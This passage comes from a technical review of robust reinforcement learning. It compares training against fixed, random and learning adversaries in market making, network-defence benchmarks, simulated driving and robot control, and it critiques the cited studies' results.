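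The adversary chose only once per episode, so it could penalize the average position but not the fluctuations around it. The final inventories are consistent with this. The original adaptive agent's average was much closer to zero than the random agent's, but their standard deviations in the standard market were about the same (0.76 and 0.74). In the 2020 study, where the adversary could reverse the drift at any step, adaptive training cut the standard deviation by almost three quarters.

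In the eight markets without drift, the original adaptive agent won the three with price impact and lost the five without it. Its smaller position probably helped in those three as well, because a market maker that has sold more than it bought has pushed the price up and so raised the value of what it owes.

Price impact and clustering don't explain the original adaptive agent's losses. It won in two of the seven markets with neither feature and in seven of the 12 with at least one, even though its adversary had controlled neither and the random agent had trained on both.

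Yang and Xu define a method as more robust if it has a higher CVaR and nothing suggests that the improvement came from a larger directional inventory. They apply the inventory check only to their extended method. The random agent's final position was almost three times the original adaptive agent's, so under the same check its five wins in falling markets would be hard to count as robustness.

### All four agents may be undertrained

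In the standard market, Yang and Xu's agents earned between 15 and 27 on average. Spooner and Savani's agents earned between 59 and 67 under the same conditions, where the theoretical limit is about 69. Yang and Xu trained for 4,000 runs of the market (800,000 time steps), while Spooner and Savani trained for a million runs. Yang and Xu grouped their runs into batches of 50. If the adversary made one choice per batch, as their description implies, it had only 80 chances to learn which choices lowered the agents' earnings.

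The fixed agent's results suggest the same thing. In the standard market, where the fixed agent trained, the randomly trained agent earned more, with an average wealth of 20.9 against 15.0. Training under varied conditions can't raise the best achievable average in that market, so the fixed agent had not finished learning. The rankings may partly reflect how quickly agents learn in each set-up, and longer training could change them.

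### What memory can tell the agent

The extended agent had a higher CVaR than the original adaptive agent in all 19 markets, and a higher one than the random agent in 18. Yang and Xu attribute this mainly to the LSTM, which they say helps the agent identify the current regime.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example of how much memory can matter. A controller has to keep a number x near zero, and x changes by

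x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, x grows without limit in both cases. A controller of the form u = kx has to bring a + k between −1 and 1. That requires a negative k when a is 1.1 and a positive k when a is −1.1, so no single k works for both.

The rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1) does work for both positive and negative a, because it uses the previous value of x instead of the current one. When a is positive, x(t−1) has the same sign as x(t), so the action pushes x towards zero. When a is negative, x(t−1) has the opposite sign to x(t), so the action has the same sign as x(t) and partly cancels a·x(t), which has the opposite sign. One step of history is enough for the controller to respond correctly without estimating a. The aim here is good average performance over random draws of a, with no adversary, so memory can help random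 training too.

In Yang and Xu's market, the agent can infer only part of the regime from the history. Changes in inventory show how often trades happen, which tells it something about order arrivals, depth and clustering. Drift and price impact affect only the price, which the agent can't see, so memory can't help it tell a rising market from a falling one. Yet the extended agent did much better than the original adaptive agent in rising markets, partly because its position was close to zero.

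Tracking bursts can't explain most of the gain either. In the seven markets with neither clustering nor impact, the extended agent beat the original one by an average of 6.8, close to its average margin of 7.1 over all 19. The margin was larger, averaging 9.5, in the four markets with clustering but no impact. This fits Yang and Xu's finding that the advantage was largest with moderate to strong clustering and little impact.

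The extended agent lost to the random agent only in the market where falling prices were the only change. Yang and Xu suggest that memory helps less there because the market has neither clustering nor impact. But six other markets also lack both, and the extended agent beat the random agent in all of them. The random agent's standing position is a simpler explanation, since it gained about 6 from the falling price.

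### Two changes at once

The extended method let the adversary control six parameters instead of three and gave the agent an LSTM, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. They also can't isolate the effect of choosing settings adaptively rather than at random. The random agent trained with six varying parameters and no LSTM, so it differed from the original adaptive agent in which parameters varied and from the extended agent in memory.

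Other work suggests that either change could matter. Acero, Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hawkes-Structured Networks for Market Making*, trained market makers under clustered orders without an adversary. In the two of their seven settings where the strength of clustering switched at random between two hidden levels, a network without memory earned 37% to 40% less than their best network, which kept running totals of past orders that faded with time. But an LSTM earned less than a network given a flat list of the last eight orders in all seven settings, even though the LSTM's internal state tracked the order rate more accurately in a separate test. This makes it harder to credit the large gain in Yang and Xu's experiment to the LSTM alone.

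An older robotics study, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), tested the effects of memory and an adversary separately. It compared agents with and without memory (an LSTM), each trained with and without a learned adversary that altered their sensor readings. On the four-legged Ant robot, the lowest average return under a range of attacks was −872 with neither, −513 with the LSTM alone, 33 with the adversary alone and 716 with both. On all four robots tested, the adversary alone helped more than the LSTM alone, and the combination did best. False sensor readings are a different problem from hidden market conditions, so the relative gains may not carry over, but the same four-way comparison would work in market making. Adding agents trained against random adversaries, with and without an LSTM, would show whether the learned adversary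 is needed.

### Why equilibrium is not enough

Spooner and Savani wrote that a market maker playing a Nash equilibrium strategy "is robust and cannot be exploited". Yang and Xu reject approximate equilibrium as a definition of robustness. An exact equilibrium is hard to verify in a game with many steps and continuous actions, so researchers can only check whether further training lets either side gain. An agent that passes this check in its training game may still do badly in other markets. Both of Yang and Xu's adaptive agents appeared close to equilibrium, but the original one had a lower CVaR than the other in all 19 markets.

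The objection is sound, because an equilibrium protects the agent only within the adversary's allowed range. The original adversary controlled three parameters, so even an exact equilibrium would guarantee nothing about clustering or price impact. The guarantee also covers average return, not CVaR, and doesn't ensure a high return in easy markets.

For the same reason, the original adaptive agent's doing worse than the random agent in ten markets doesn't show that it failed at the game it was trained on. The random agent's CVaR was negative in three markets, all with sparse orders and rising prices, and the original agent's was positive in all three.

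## Why does training against a fixed adversary transfer poorly?

The agent that Yang and Xu trained against a fixed adversary did worst on average, probably in part because it was undertrained. But even an agent that reliably beats a fixed opponent can fail badly against a new one. The clearest evidence comes from network defence, where researchers have mostly trained defenders against scripted attackers and have recently begun testing them against attackers that learn.

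### What a best response leaves out

Suppose an opponent follows a fixed strategy ω₀ and takes action b in state s with probability ω₀(b | s). If the agent takes action a, the probability that the next state is s′ is

P₀(s′ | s, a) = Σ ω₀(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b.

The probabilities on the left-hand side no longer contain the opponent's action, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. The solution is a best response to ω₀. A different opponent would change these probabilities and create a different problem.

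Several policies may perform equally well against ω₀ but very differently against other opponents. Training against ω₀ gives them all the same return, because the return depends only on what the policy does in states that the agent and ω₀ reach together. Learning therefore doesn't correct poor choices in other states. A new opponent can steer the agent into those states, where one poor action may lead to even less familiar states.

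*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this effect by training pairs of agents in a small laser-tag game, repeating the training with different random seeds, and then pairing agents from different runs. The average return fell 34.2%, from 30.44 with an agent's own training partner to 20.03 with one from another run, although both partners had learned the same game with the same algorithm. The training partners were learning too, so agents can overfit even to opponents that aren't fixed. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) also warns that an agent can adjust so closely to its current opponent that it does badly against others.

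A policy can also come to rely on regularities that have nothing to do with the task. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tested a leading defender in CAGE Challenge 2, a public benchmark that simulates a company network of 13 machines. The defender, from Cardiff University, receives the state of the network as a list, with the machines always in the same order. When Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the list but kept the network and attackers the same, the defender's return fell from −13.2 to −699.1 against one scripted attacker and from −16.3 to −520.5 against another. Their own defender, which represents the network as a graph, got the same scores in any order (−41.8 and −20.5), but these were worse than the Cardiff defender's scores in the usual order. The experiment changed the order of the machines and not the opponent, but a scripted attacker's behavior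 is just as constant during training, and a policy can rely on it in the same way.

### New attackers in network defence

In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker starts on an ordinary user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt a critical server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a safe state. Returns are sums of penalties, so zero is the best possible score. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line takes the most direct route to the server, while Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

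The defender doesn't know which attacker it is facing. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first CAGE challenge trained one policy against each of the two scripted attackers and a third policy to choose between them. That suits a contest where the attackers are known in advance, but the defender has only those two policies to use against a new attacker.

Switching a defender from one scripted adversary to the other does little harm to its score. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained one defender only against Meander, and it scored −15.9 against B-line. Another, trained only against B-line, scored −20.8 against Meander. Both scores are within five points of the Cardiff defender's. However, the two scripts have the same actions and target, so this is a mild test of transfer.

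A larger change to the attacker's script can raise a defender's losses far more. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, altered the scripted attacker in a later challenge, CAGE Challenge 4, so that it had the same actions but took control of machines faster and spent more of its time causing damage. The losses of two leading defenders rose about sixfold, from 187.3 to 1,115.7 and from 136.4 to 842.8. Neither defender was retrained, so their losses may have risen partly because the new attacker was harder to stop, as well as because it was unfamiliar.

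Retraining a defender against the new attacker helps to separate the two. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) did this in CAGE Challenge 2. They gave the attacker the ability to flood machines with traffic, the ability to break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%, or both. No script existed for using these abilities well, so they trained attackers by reinforcement learning against fixed defenders, rewarding each stage of progress towards the server. They then retrained one defender, KEEP, against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two old scripts.

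Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. The table gives its other returns, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| New abilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
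| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both abilities, the learned attacker disrupted the server in 63% of time steps before KEEP was retrained and in none afterwards. A good defence against this attacker therefore existed, and most of the original loss occurred because KEEP had not been trained against it.

KEEP mostly kept its performance against the two old scripted attackers, losing between 2 and 10 points, and neither script ever disrupted the server. That loss is small if the new attackers are a real threat. When the attackers had no new abilities, however, retraining gained 6.2 points against the learned attacker and lost 2.9 and 4.3 against the scripts. The retraining mixture included the old scripts, so the experiment can't show how much performance KEEP would have lost without them.

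The Cardiff defender failed even when the attacker had no new abilities. Neither script ever disrupted the server it was defending, but a learned attacker with the same actions did so in 66% of time steps. KEEP allowed no disruption in the same test. The Cardiff defender uses a simple rule to guess which script it is facing, then applies a policy trained for that script. This may explain its weakness, although the two defenders also represent the network differently. Its perfect record against the scripts was little evidence of how it would perform against other ways of using the same actions.

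The retrained KEEP may have a similar weakness. The learned attacker was no longer learning when KEEP trained against it, so KEEP was again learning a response to a short list of fixed opponents. Potteiger and colleagues didn't train another attacker against the retrained KEEP, so its score of −39.7 is against an opponent it had trained with.

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, tested defenders trained under more varied conditions. In each training episode, the attacker used one of three simple search strategies, drawn at random, on one of 30 versions of a network. Nyberg and colleagues separately trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. With no defender present, it scored −301 on networks it hadn't seen, compared with −717 for the best search strategy. Every defender's return fell significantly against this learned attacker.

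They suggest that the search strategies used the available routes about equally, while the learned attacker preferred a faster route that set off fewer alerts. The defenders had therefore seen relatively little of that route. But the return also fell for a defender that was a hand-written rule, which reacted immediately to any alert. This defender had never been trained, so overfitting can't explain its loss. An attacker that moves fast and sets off few alerts is harder for any defender that relies on alerts. Because no defender was retrained against this attacker, the experiment can't show how much of the loss was avoidable.

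### Driving in traffic that adapts

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares fixed and changing opponents in simulated traffic. In its method, ADV-0, each episode starts from a recorded traffic scene and the adversary controls one of the other vehicles.

A generator trained on real driving proposes 32 paths for that vehicle. For each path, the program estimates the return Ĵ that the agent's car would earn, based on the car's five most recent drives through the same scene. It then chooses path k with probability proportional to

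exp(−Ĵₖ/τ).

A very small τ would make the most harmful path the choice almost every time, while a large one would make the choice nearly random. ADV-0 uses τ = 0.1, which favours harmful paths but keeps some variety.

After every five updates to the car's policy, the program also updates the generator. It compares pairs of proposed paths and makes the generator more likely to produce the one with the lower estimated return for the car. A penalty keeps the generator close to its original model of real traffic. As the car learns to handle one manoeuvre, its recent drives change the estimates, and the generator shifts towards manoeuvres the car still handles poorly.

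The main experiment trained cars on 400 scenes in five kinds of traffic and tested them on 100 new scenes. In the first kind, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the second, a hand-written rule made one vehicle cut in or brake. In the third, an earlier method called CAT picked likely collisions from a generator that never changed. The fourth used ADV-0 with its generator frozen, and the fifth used the full version of ADV-0. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. None of the cars trained against SAGE, another traffic generator.

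| Training traffic | Recorded | Hand-written | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Hand-written | 20.1 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, frozen | 16.7 | 23.9 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0, full | 15.9 | 21.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 24.0 |

The full version had the fewest crashes in every kind of test traffic. The paper argues that the earlier methods overfit, often doing well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. The table doesn't fit that explanation very well. If overfitting were the main problem, each group of cars should have had an advantage in its own traffic. But cars trained on recorded traffic had the most crashes even in recorded traffic, and cars trained with the hand-written rule did worse under that rule than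 cars trained with CAT or ADV-0. More likely, a car learns more from the same 400 scenes when the traffic is difficult and varied.

The table also can't show the full effect of an adversary that changes, because CAT and the frozen version of ADV-0 already use the car's current policy to choose paths. Letting the generator learn as well lowered the mean crash rate by 1.8 percentage points, out of a total difference of 8 points between recorded traffic and full ADV-0.

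A smaller experiment with one learning algorithm better isolates the effect of continual updating. The cars crashed in 37.8% of episodes when the generator learned from a set of comparisons fixed in advance, and in 25.5% when the comparisons followed the car's current policy. Cars trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 34.4% of episodes, so in this test training against the outdated adversary was worse than training without one.

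The benefits extended to dangerous situations that no adversary had generated. The test used 500 recorded scenes selected for rare or risky events, with other vehicles reacting to the car. Cars trained with full ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of episodes, compared with 74% for those trained with the hand-written rule, 83% with CAT and 90% with recorded traffic.

### When a fixed adversary is the right choice

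A fixed opponent makes learning easier because the problem stays the same while the agent improves. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommends fixed attackers for early experiments, where they make errors easier to trace. It also warns that defenders trained only against such attackers are likely to generalise poorly.

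Training against a fixed opponent is also faster, since there is no second learner to train. In the driving study, a million training steps took 4.5 hours with ADV-0's generator frozen and 5.9 hours with it learning.

Fixed attackers also make scores easier to reproduce. Rice and colleagues reran the two leading defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 and got −191.3 and −131.3, close to the published −193.7 and −129.5. Scores still vary against a fixed attacker because the defenders choose their actions partly at random. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 episodes could differ by as much as 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points separating the top two entries on the leaderboard.

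If the deployed threat is known and won't change, a best response to it is what the designer wants. A robot arm that always carries the same load doesn't need to handle others, and preparing it for them may make it worse at its actual job. Likewise, KEEP would have lost points against the old scripts for no benefit if no new attacker ever appeared. A constant adversary can even be enough for a threat that varies if one setting is the worst for every policy, as the harsh wind is in the walking-robot example.

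These conditions are more common in physical control than in security, because a load doesn't change in response to the controller, while an attacker can study a defence and look for what it misses. Scripted attackers are still useful in security as part of a larger training mixture and as a check that a defender hasn't lost its ability to stop known attacks.

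## What does random sampling cover, and what does it miss?

Drawing opponents or conditions at random keeps an agent from relying on the features of a single one. But the agent still trains mostly on those the sampler draws often, and it may stay weak on those that rarely or never come up.

In robotics, the usual form of random sampling is domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to train an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images, the detector located objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. They reasoned that if a simulator varies enough, the real world may look like another variation. Muratore and colleagues trace the practice to 1995, when researchers transferred a controller to a real robot after adding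 random noise to its simulated sensors and motors.

### How it works

To randomise physics, the designer chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range and a distribution for each. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values and loads them into the simulator, usually without showing them to the policy. Earlier methods drew a set of simulators once and kept reusing it. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes the ability to run many new draws in parallel as a key reason for the method's success.

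Because training maximises the average return, whether it gives up on a rare condition depends on how rare and how costly that condition is. Suppose a change to the policy gains g in ordinary conditions and loses L in a condition with probability p. The change raises the average return whenever

(1 − p)·g > p·L.

If the probability p of the rare condition is 1%, a policy change that gains 1 point in ordinary conditions raises the average score as long as it loses less than 99 points in the rare one. Longer training doesn't correct this, even if the agent meets the rare condition thousands of times, because training maximizes the average score.

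Agents' ability to stay within safety limits can suffer in the same way. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run, then tested them under altered physics. The limit allowed an agent to break a safety rule in an average of no more than 100 steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows reward and violations relative to standard training, and its last column shows how often agents stayed within the limit.

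| Training | Reward | Violations | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% |
| Domain randomisation | 1.14 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 1.02 | 1.02 | 55% |
| Adversary, 5% of the time | 1.05 | 0.48 | 82% |
| Adversary, 10% of the time | 0.95 | 0.28 | 88% |

Domain randomisation earned the highest reward but broke the safety limit in about a quarter of test cases, even though half of the test environments had also been used in training. Queeney and colleagues think the likely cause is its focus on average performance. For example, a policy that breaks the rule 20 times in one environment and 170 times in another averages 95, so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it in the second environment.

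The adversary took over the agent's actions at random moments and learned to cause safety violations. Training against it made the agents safer, but when it took over 10% of the time, their reward fell below that of standard training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing disturbances adaptively, because the adversary changed actions while domain randomisation changed physics. Queeney and colleagues' own method leaves the task unchanged and makes recorded outcomes look worse when the agent estimates future rewards and violations. It was safe in 87% of cases, with a relative reward of 1.06, so safety doesn't require an adversary that interferes with the task.

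### Choosing the range and the distribution

When Queeney and colleagues randomised a different parameter from the one that changed in testing, agents were safe in only 55% of cases, barely better than with no randomisation. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few parameters known to matter, because the work needed to estimate average performance grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) similarly randomises relatively few parameters, over wide ranges, because this made tuning easier. Randomising the strength of the motors' response had no clear benefit on the real robot.

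A range that is too narrow may not include the real system. If the range is so wide that the policy trains across very different dynamics, the policy may act cautiously and lose precision even on the standard robot, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). It recommends measuring the real system as accurately as practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also warns that heavy randomisation can do worse than mild randomisation.

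Wide ranges can also make learning harder even without a trade-off between conditions. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to balance a pole using images with randomly coloured backgrounds. An agent trained on an eighth of all possible colours learned more slowly than one trained only on white, and an agent trained on half of them also performed worse. In a car-racing game, an agent trained on the full range of colours failed to learn. The background has no effect on which action is best, so a single policy could have been optimal for every colour, but the randomly trained agents had difficulty finding it. Slaoui and colleagues had more success training on one background while penalising the network if its internal features changed with the colour.

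The shape of the distribution also matters. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that including the true value in a range helps little if the sampler almost never draws values near it. This happens easily when a dangerous condition requires several parameters to be extreme at once. If four parameters vary independently and uniformly, all four fall in their worst tenth in only one draw in 10,000.

Independent draws can also produce impossible combinations. Static friction should be no lower than dynamic friction, because starting an object sliding normally takes at least as much force as keeping it sliding. If a program draws both from the same range and sets the two values equal whenever a pair is impossible, half of all pairs end up equal. The bicycle project found a similar build-up of equal pairs. It now draws dynamic friction first, then static friction from the values at or above it. This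 spreads the pairs more evenly, though they are still denser where dynamic friction is high, because static friction then has a narrower range.

### When theory says it transfers

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) represent the simulator as a set of possible worlds that includes the real one. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average return over this set, and that the policy can use memory. They examine how far this policy's return in the real world falls short of the best possible.

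Suppose there is some policy whose shortfall is at most C in every world. Its average shortfall is then at most C as well. The domain-randomised policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall can't be larger. Since a shortfall is never negative, the real world's contribution to the average can't exceed C either. If the sampler draws the real world with probability p, then

p × shortfall in the real world ≤ C, so shortfall in the real world ≤ C/p.

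The limit is therefore 10C for a world that makes up 10% of draws and 100C for one that makes up 1%. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the real conditions become rarer in training. When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero, so p is instead the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and the bound includes a small extra term for the remaining difference.

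Memory helps keep C small by letting the agent work out which world it is in. For a finite set of worlds, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the total shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length. If the episode is 100 times as long, the bound on the total is about 10 times as high, and the bound per step is about a tenth as high. Without memory, there may be no policy that does well in every world, as with the controller that had to handle both a = 1.1 and a = −1.1.

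The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. This condition doesn't hold if a robot can fall and be unable to get up. Chen and colleagues show that without it, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the episode's length, so the guarantee fails for some of the tasks where robustness matters most.

For linear systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares domain randomisation with robust control, which prepares for the worst case. It finds that domain randomisation can use data more efficiently, but only with a carefully designed sampling distribution.

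### Rare sequences of ordinary disturbances

A sampler can draw every individual disturbance often and still almost never produce a dangerous sequence. Suppose a robot receives a push to the left or right at each of 20 steps. If the program chooses each direction independently with equal probability, the chance that all 20 pushes go the same way is

2 × (1/2)²⁰ = 1/524,288.

A steady push in one direction would happen about twice in a million training episodes. If the program instead chooses one direction at the start of each episode and keeps it, every episode has one.

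The second method, by contrast, never produces a push that changes direction, so it generates only two of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. A compromise is to keep the previous direction with 90% probability at each step. The push then stays the same throughout in about 14% of episodes and reverses exactly once in about 29%. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing parameters on the timescale at which they vary in reality, which for wind may be neither every step nor once per episode.

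Random sampling doesn't target the agent's weaknesses, even when the disturbances have a realistic timescale. The most harmful push may depend on the robot's position and speed, just as the most harmful price trend depended on the market maker's inventory. An adaptive adversary can search for harmful sequences of disturbances instead of relying on chance to produce them.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a lander in a simulated Moon landing. The lander, modelled as a point mass, chose the direction and strength of its thrust. It first learned to land from random starting conditions without disturbances, then practised with random disturbances of increasing strength, and finally took turns training with an adversary.

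The adversary controlled an outside force, an error in the direction of thrust and a loss of engine efficiency. These disturbances had the same limits as the random ones, and the adversary could change each disturbance only gradually. Its reward was the lander's final distance from the landing pad.

The adversary, trained against a frozen copy of the second-stage policy, found sequences of disturbances that made landings significantly less precise. Each disturbance was within the range used in random training, and the lander could observe its current value, so the loss of precision seems to have come from how the disturbances changed over time.

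Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then tested the policy from each stage in 100 simulated landings per scenario. They increased the disturbances separately and together, sometimes beyond the training range. The first policy performed worse as soon as disturbances appeared, and random training helped in most conditions. Adversarial training gave better results under large disturbances but made landings under mild ones less precise.

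Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The adversarially trained policy had received an extra stage of training, and they don't compare it with a policy that spent the same time on more random disturbances. A comparison with random disturbances that changed gradually would help show how much of the adversary's success came from persistence and how much from aiming. Testing on 100 landings can also miss rare failures. A policy that failed 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

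To limit the loss of precision, they suggest mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial episodes throughout training.

### Tilting the draws towards hard cases

A designer can also keep random sampling but train more on the draws that go badly. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) does this without a second learner. In each round, it draws 240 simulators and runs one episode in each. It then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes when ε = 10%. This approximately maximises the CVaR.

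They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, varying its torso mass, joint damping and inertia, and ground friction. The table shows returns over a grid of test settings.

| Episodes used for learning | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| All draws | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
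| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst 10% of draws lowered the mean return by 5% compared with training on all draws, but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that a return above 2,500 roughly means the robot kept moving without falling. By that measure, the robot failed in more than a quarter of the tests after ordinary domain randomisation, and in fewer than a tenth after training on the worst 10%.

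Training on only the worst 5% of episodes gave lower results on every measure except the 5th percentile, where the gain was small, possibly because each update relied on only 12 episodes. Learning was also unstable when ε, the share of episodes used, was small from the start, because punishing bad episodes discouraged the exploration needed to find good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst ones for the next 100.

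The policy also handled some changes it hadn't trained on. When every training simulator had the same torso mass, it still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied in training.

EPOpt can only select from what the sampler produces. If the program chose each episode's 20 pushes independently, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing a steady push even once in the 48,000 episodes of its 200 rounds. The method also can't help when the range is too wide to learn. In Slaoui and colleagues' racing game, a version that trained only on colours with below-average scores failed as well.

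Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, train a group of samplers to choose the simulator settings. They run the same policy in a standard simulator and in one with altered parameters, and train another network, the discriminator, to tell the two runs apart. The samplers earn a reward for proposing settings that the discriminator classifies as altered, and another term in their training discourages them from all proposing the same setting. As the policy learns to behave in a setting as it does in the standard simulator, the reward for proposing that setting falls and the samplers shift to other settings.

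In one test, an agent had to land a spacecraft with an engine strength between 8 and 20. An agent trained with uniform sampling could not handle low values, which were the hardest, while one trained with the active method performed nearly as well as an agent trained only on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The active method's samplers drew almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones. On two real robot arms, the active method performed as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less.

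Rewarding difference doesn't always favor harder settings, because a setting can also stand out by being easier than the standard one. Impossible settings in the range cause a more serious problem. Mehta and colleagues first let engine strength go as low as 6, but below about 8 the spacecraft nearly always hit the ground too fast. The samplers concentrated on these settings, and the agent learned poor policies. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return would have the same incentive to choose them.

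### Samplers that look for solvable cases

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, address this problem by rewarding the sampler when the agent does well. Their method, GoFlow, chooses both the policy π and the sampling distribution p to maximise

E[J(π, ω)] + αH(p) − βD.

The first term is the average return when settings ω are drawn from p. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is higher when the draws are more spread out, and D measures how much p has changed since the last update. Without the entropy term, the sampler could always choose the easiest setting.

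For a given policy, and ignoring the last term, the best distribution draws each setting with probability proportional to

exp(J(π, ω)/α).

With α = 10, GoFlow draws a setting where the agent earns 100 about 7.4 times as often as one where it earns 80. This avoids wasting training on impossible settings, but it may neglect hard, solvable ones. A larger α reduces this risk by spreading the draws more evenly. The driving method ADV-0 used the same kind of formula with a minus sign, so it favoured paths where the car did badly.

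The distribution is a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one. This lets it represent dependencies between parameters, such as a heavy robot being manageable only on a surface with good grip. Curtis and colleagues compared methods by coverage, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn settings in which the policy's return passed a threshold. GoFlow matched or beat a single fixed setting, uniform sampling and three earlier learned samplers in every simulated task. However, the researchers deliberately chose wide ranges with many infeasible settings, which suits their method. Coverage also doesn't measure how badly the policy does in the settings where it fails.

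Other methods start with easier conditions and add harder ones later. *Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomisation, which widens a parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within its current range. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a normalising flow to sample 25 parameters of a building simulator, and lets the distribution spread as the heating and cooling policy improves.

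A learned sampler keeps changing the agent's training distribution, which can make learning less stable. Curtis and colleagues report that GoFlow's results varied more because training the flow was occasionally unstable. Raising β slowed the changes in the distribution and reduced the problem, but the agent then needed more training data.

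## Why is training against a learning adversary unstable?

Unlike GoFlow's sampler, an adaptive adversary is rewarded when the agent does badly, which adds to the instability. The agent's task changes whenever the adversary learns, the two can keep adapting to each other without converging, and a strong adversary can make all of the agent's actions equally useless.

### The original algorithm

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced RARL, the method that most later work extends or uses as a baseline. The agent controls a simulated robot that the adversary pushes at every step, and both see the same state. Training goes as follows:

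1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both policies acting, and use them to update the agent. Repeat this a set number of times, with a new batch each time.
3. Freeze the agent and update the adversary in the same way.
4. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The opponent stays the same within each phase, so a standard learning algorithm is enough. Pinto and colleagues used one that limits how much a policy can change in a single update.

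Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL agents per task with different random seeds and compared them with agents trained without an adversary. In tests without disturbances, the RARL agents had a higher mean return on all four walking, hopping and swimming tasks. The gap between the best agents from each group was smaller. RARL's best agent scored 5,854 against 5,418 on the two-legged Walker2d and 5,444 against 5,093 on the running robot HalfCheetah, but slightly less on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). The RARL agents also did better when mass and friction changed. When they froze the finished agents and trained a new adversary against each one, the RARL agents again did better.

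Pinto and colleagues list improved training stability among their results, meaning that more of the 50 runs ended with a good policy. Later researchers who call this kind of training unstable mostly mean what happens within a run. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that learning becomes unstable when the adversary's forces are very large.

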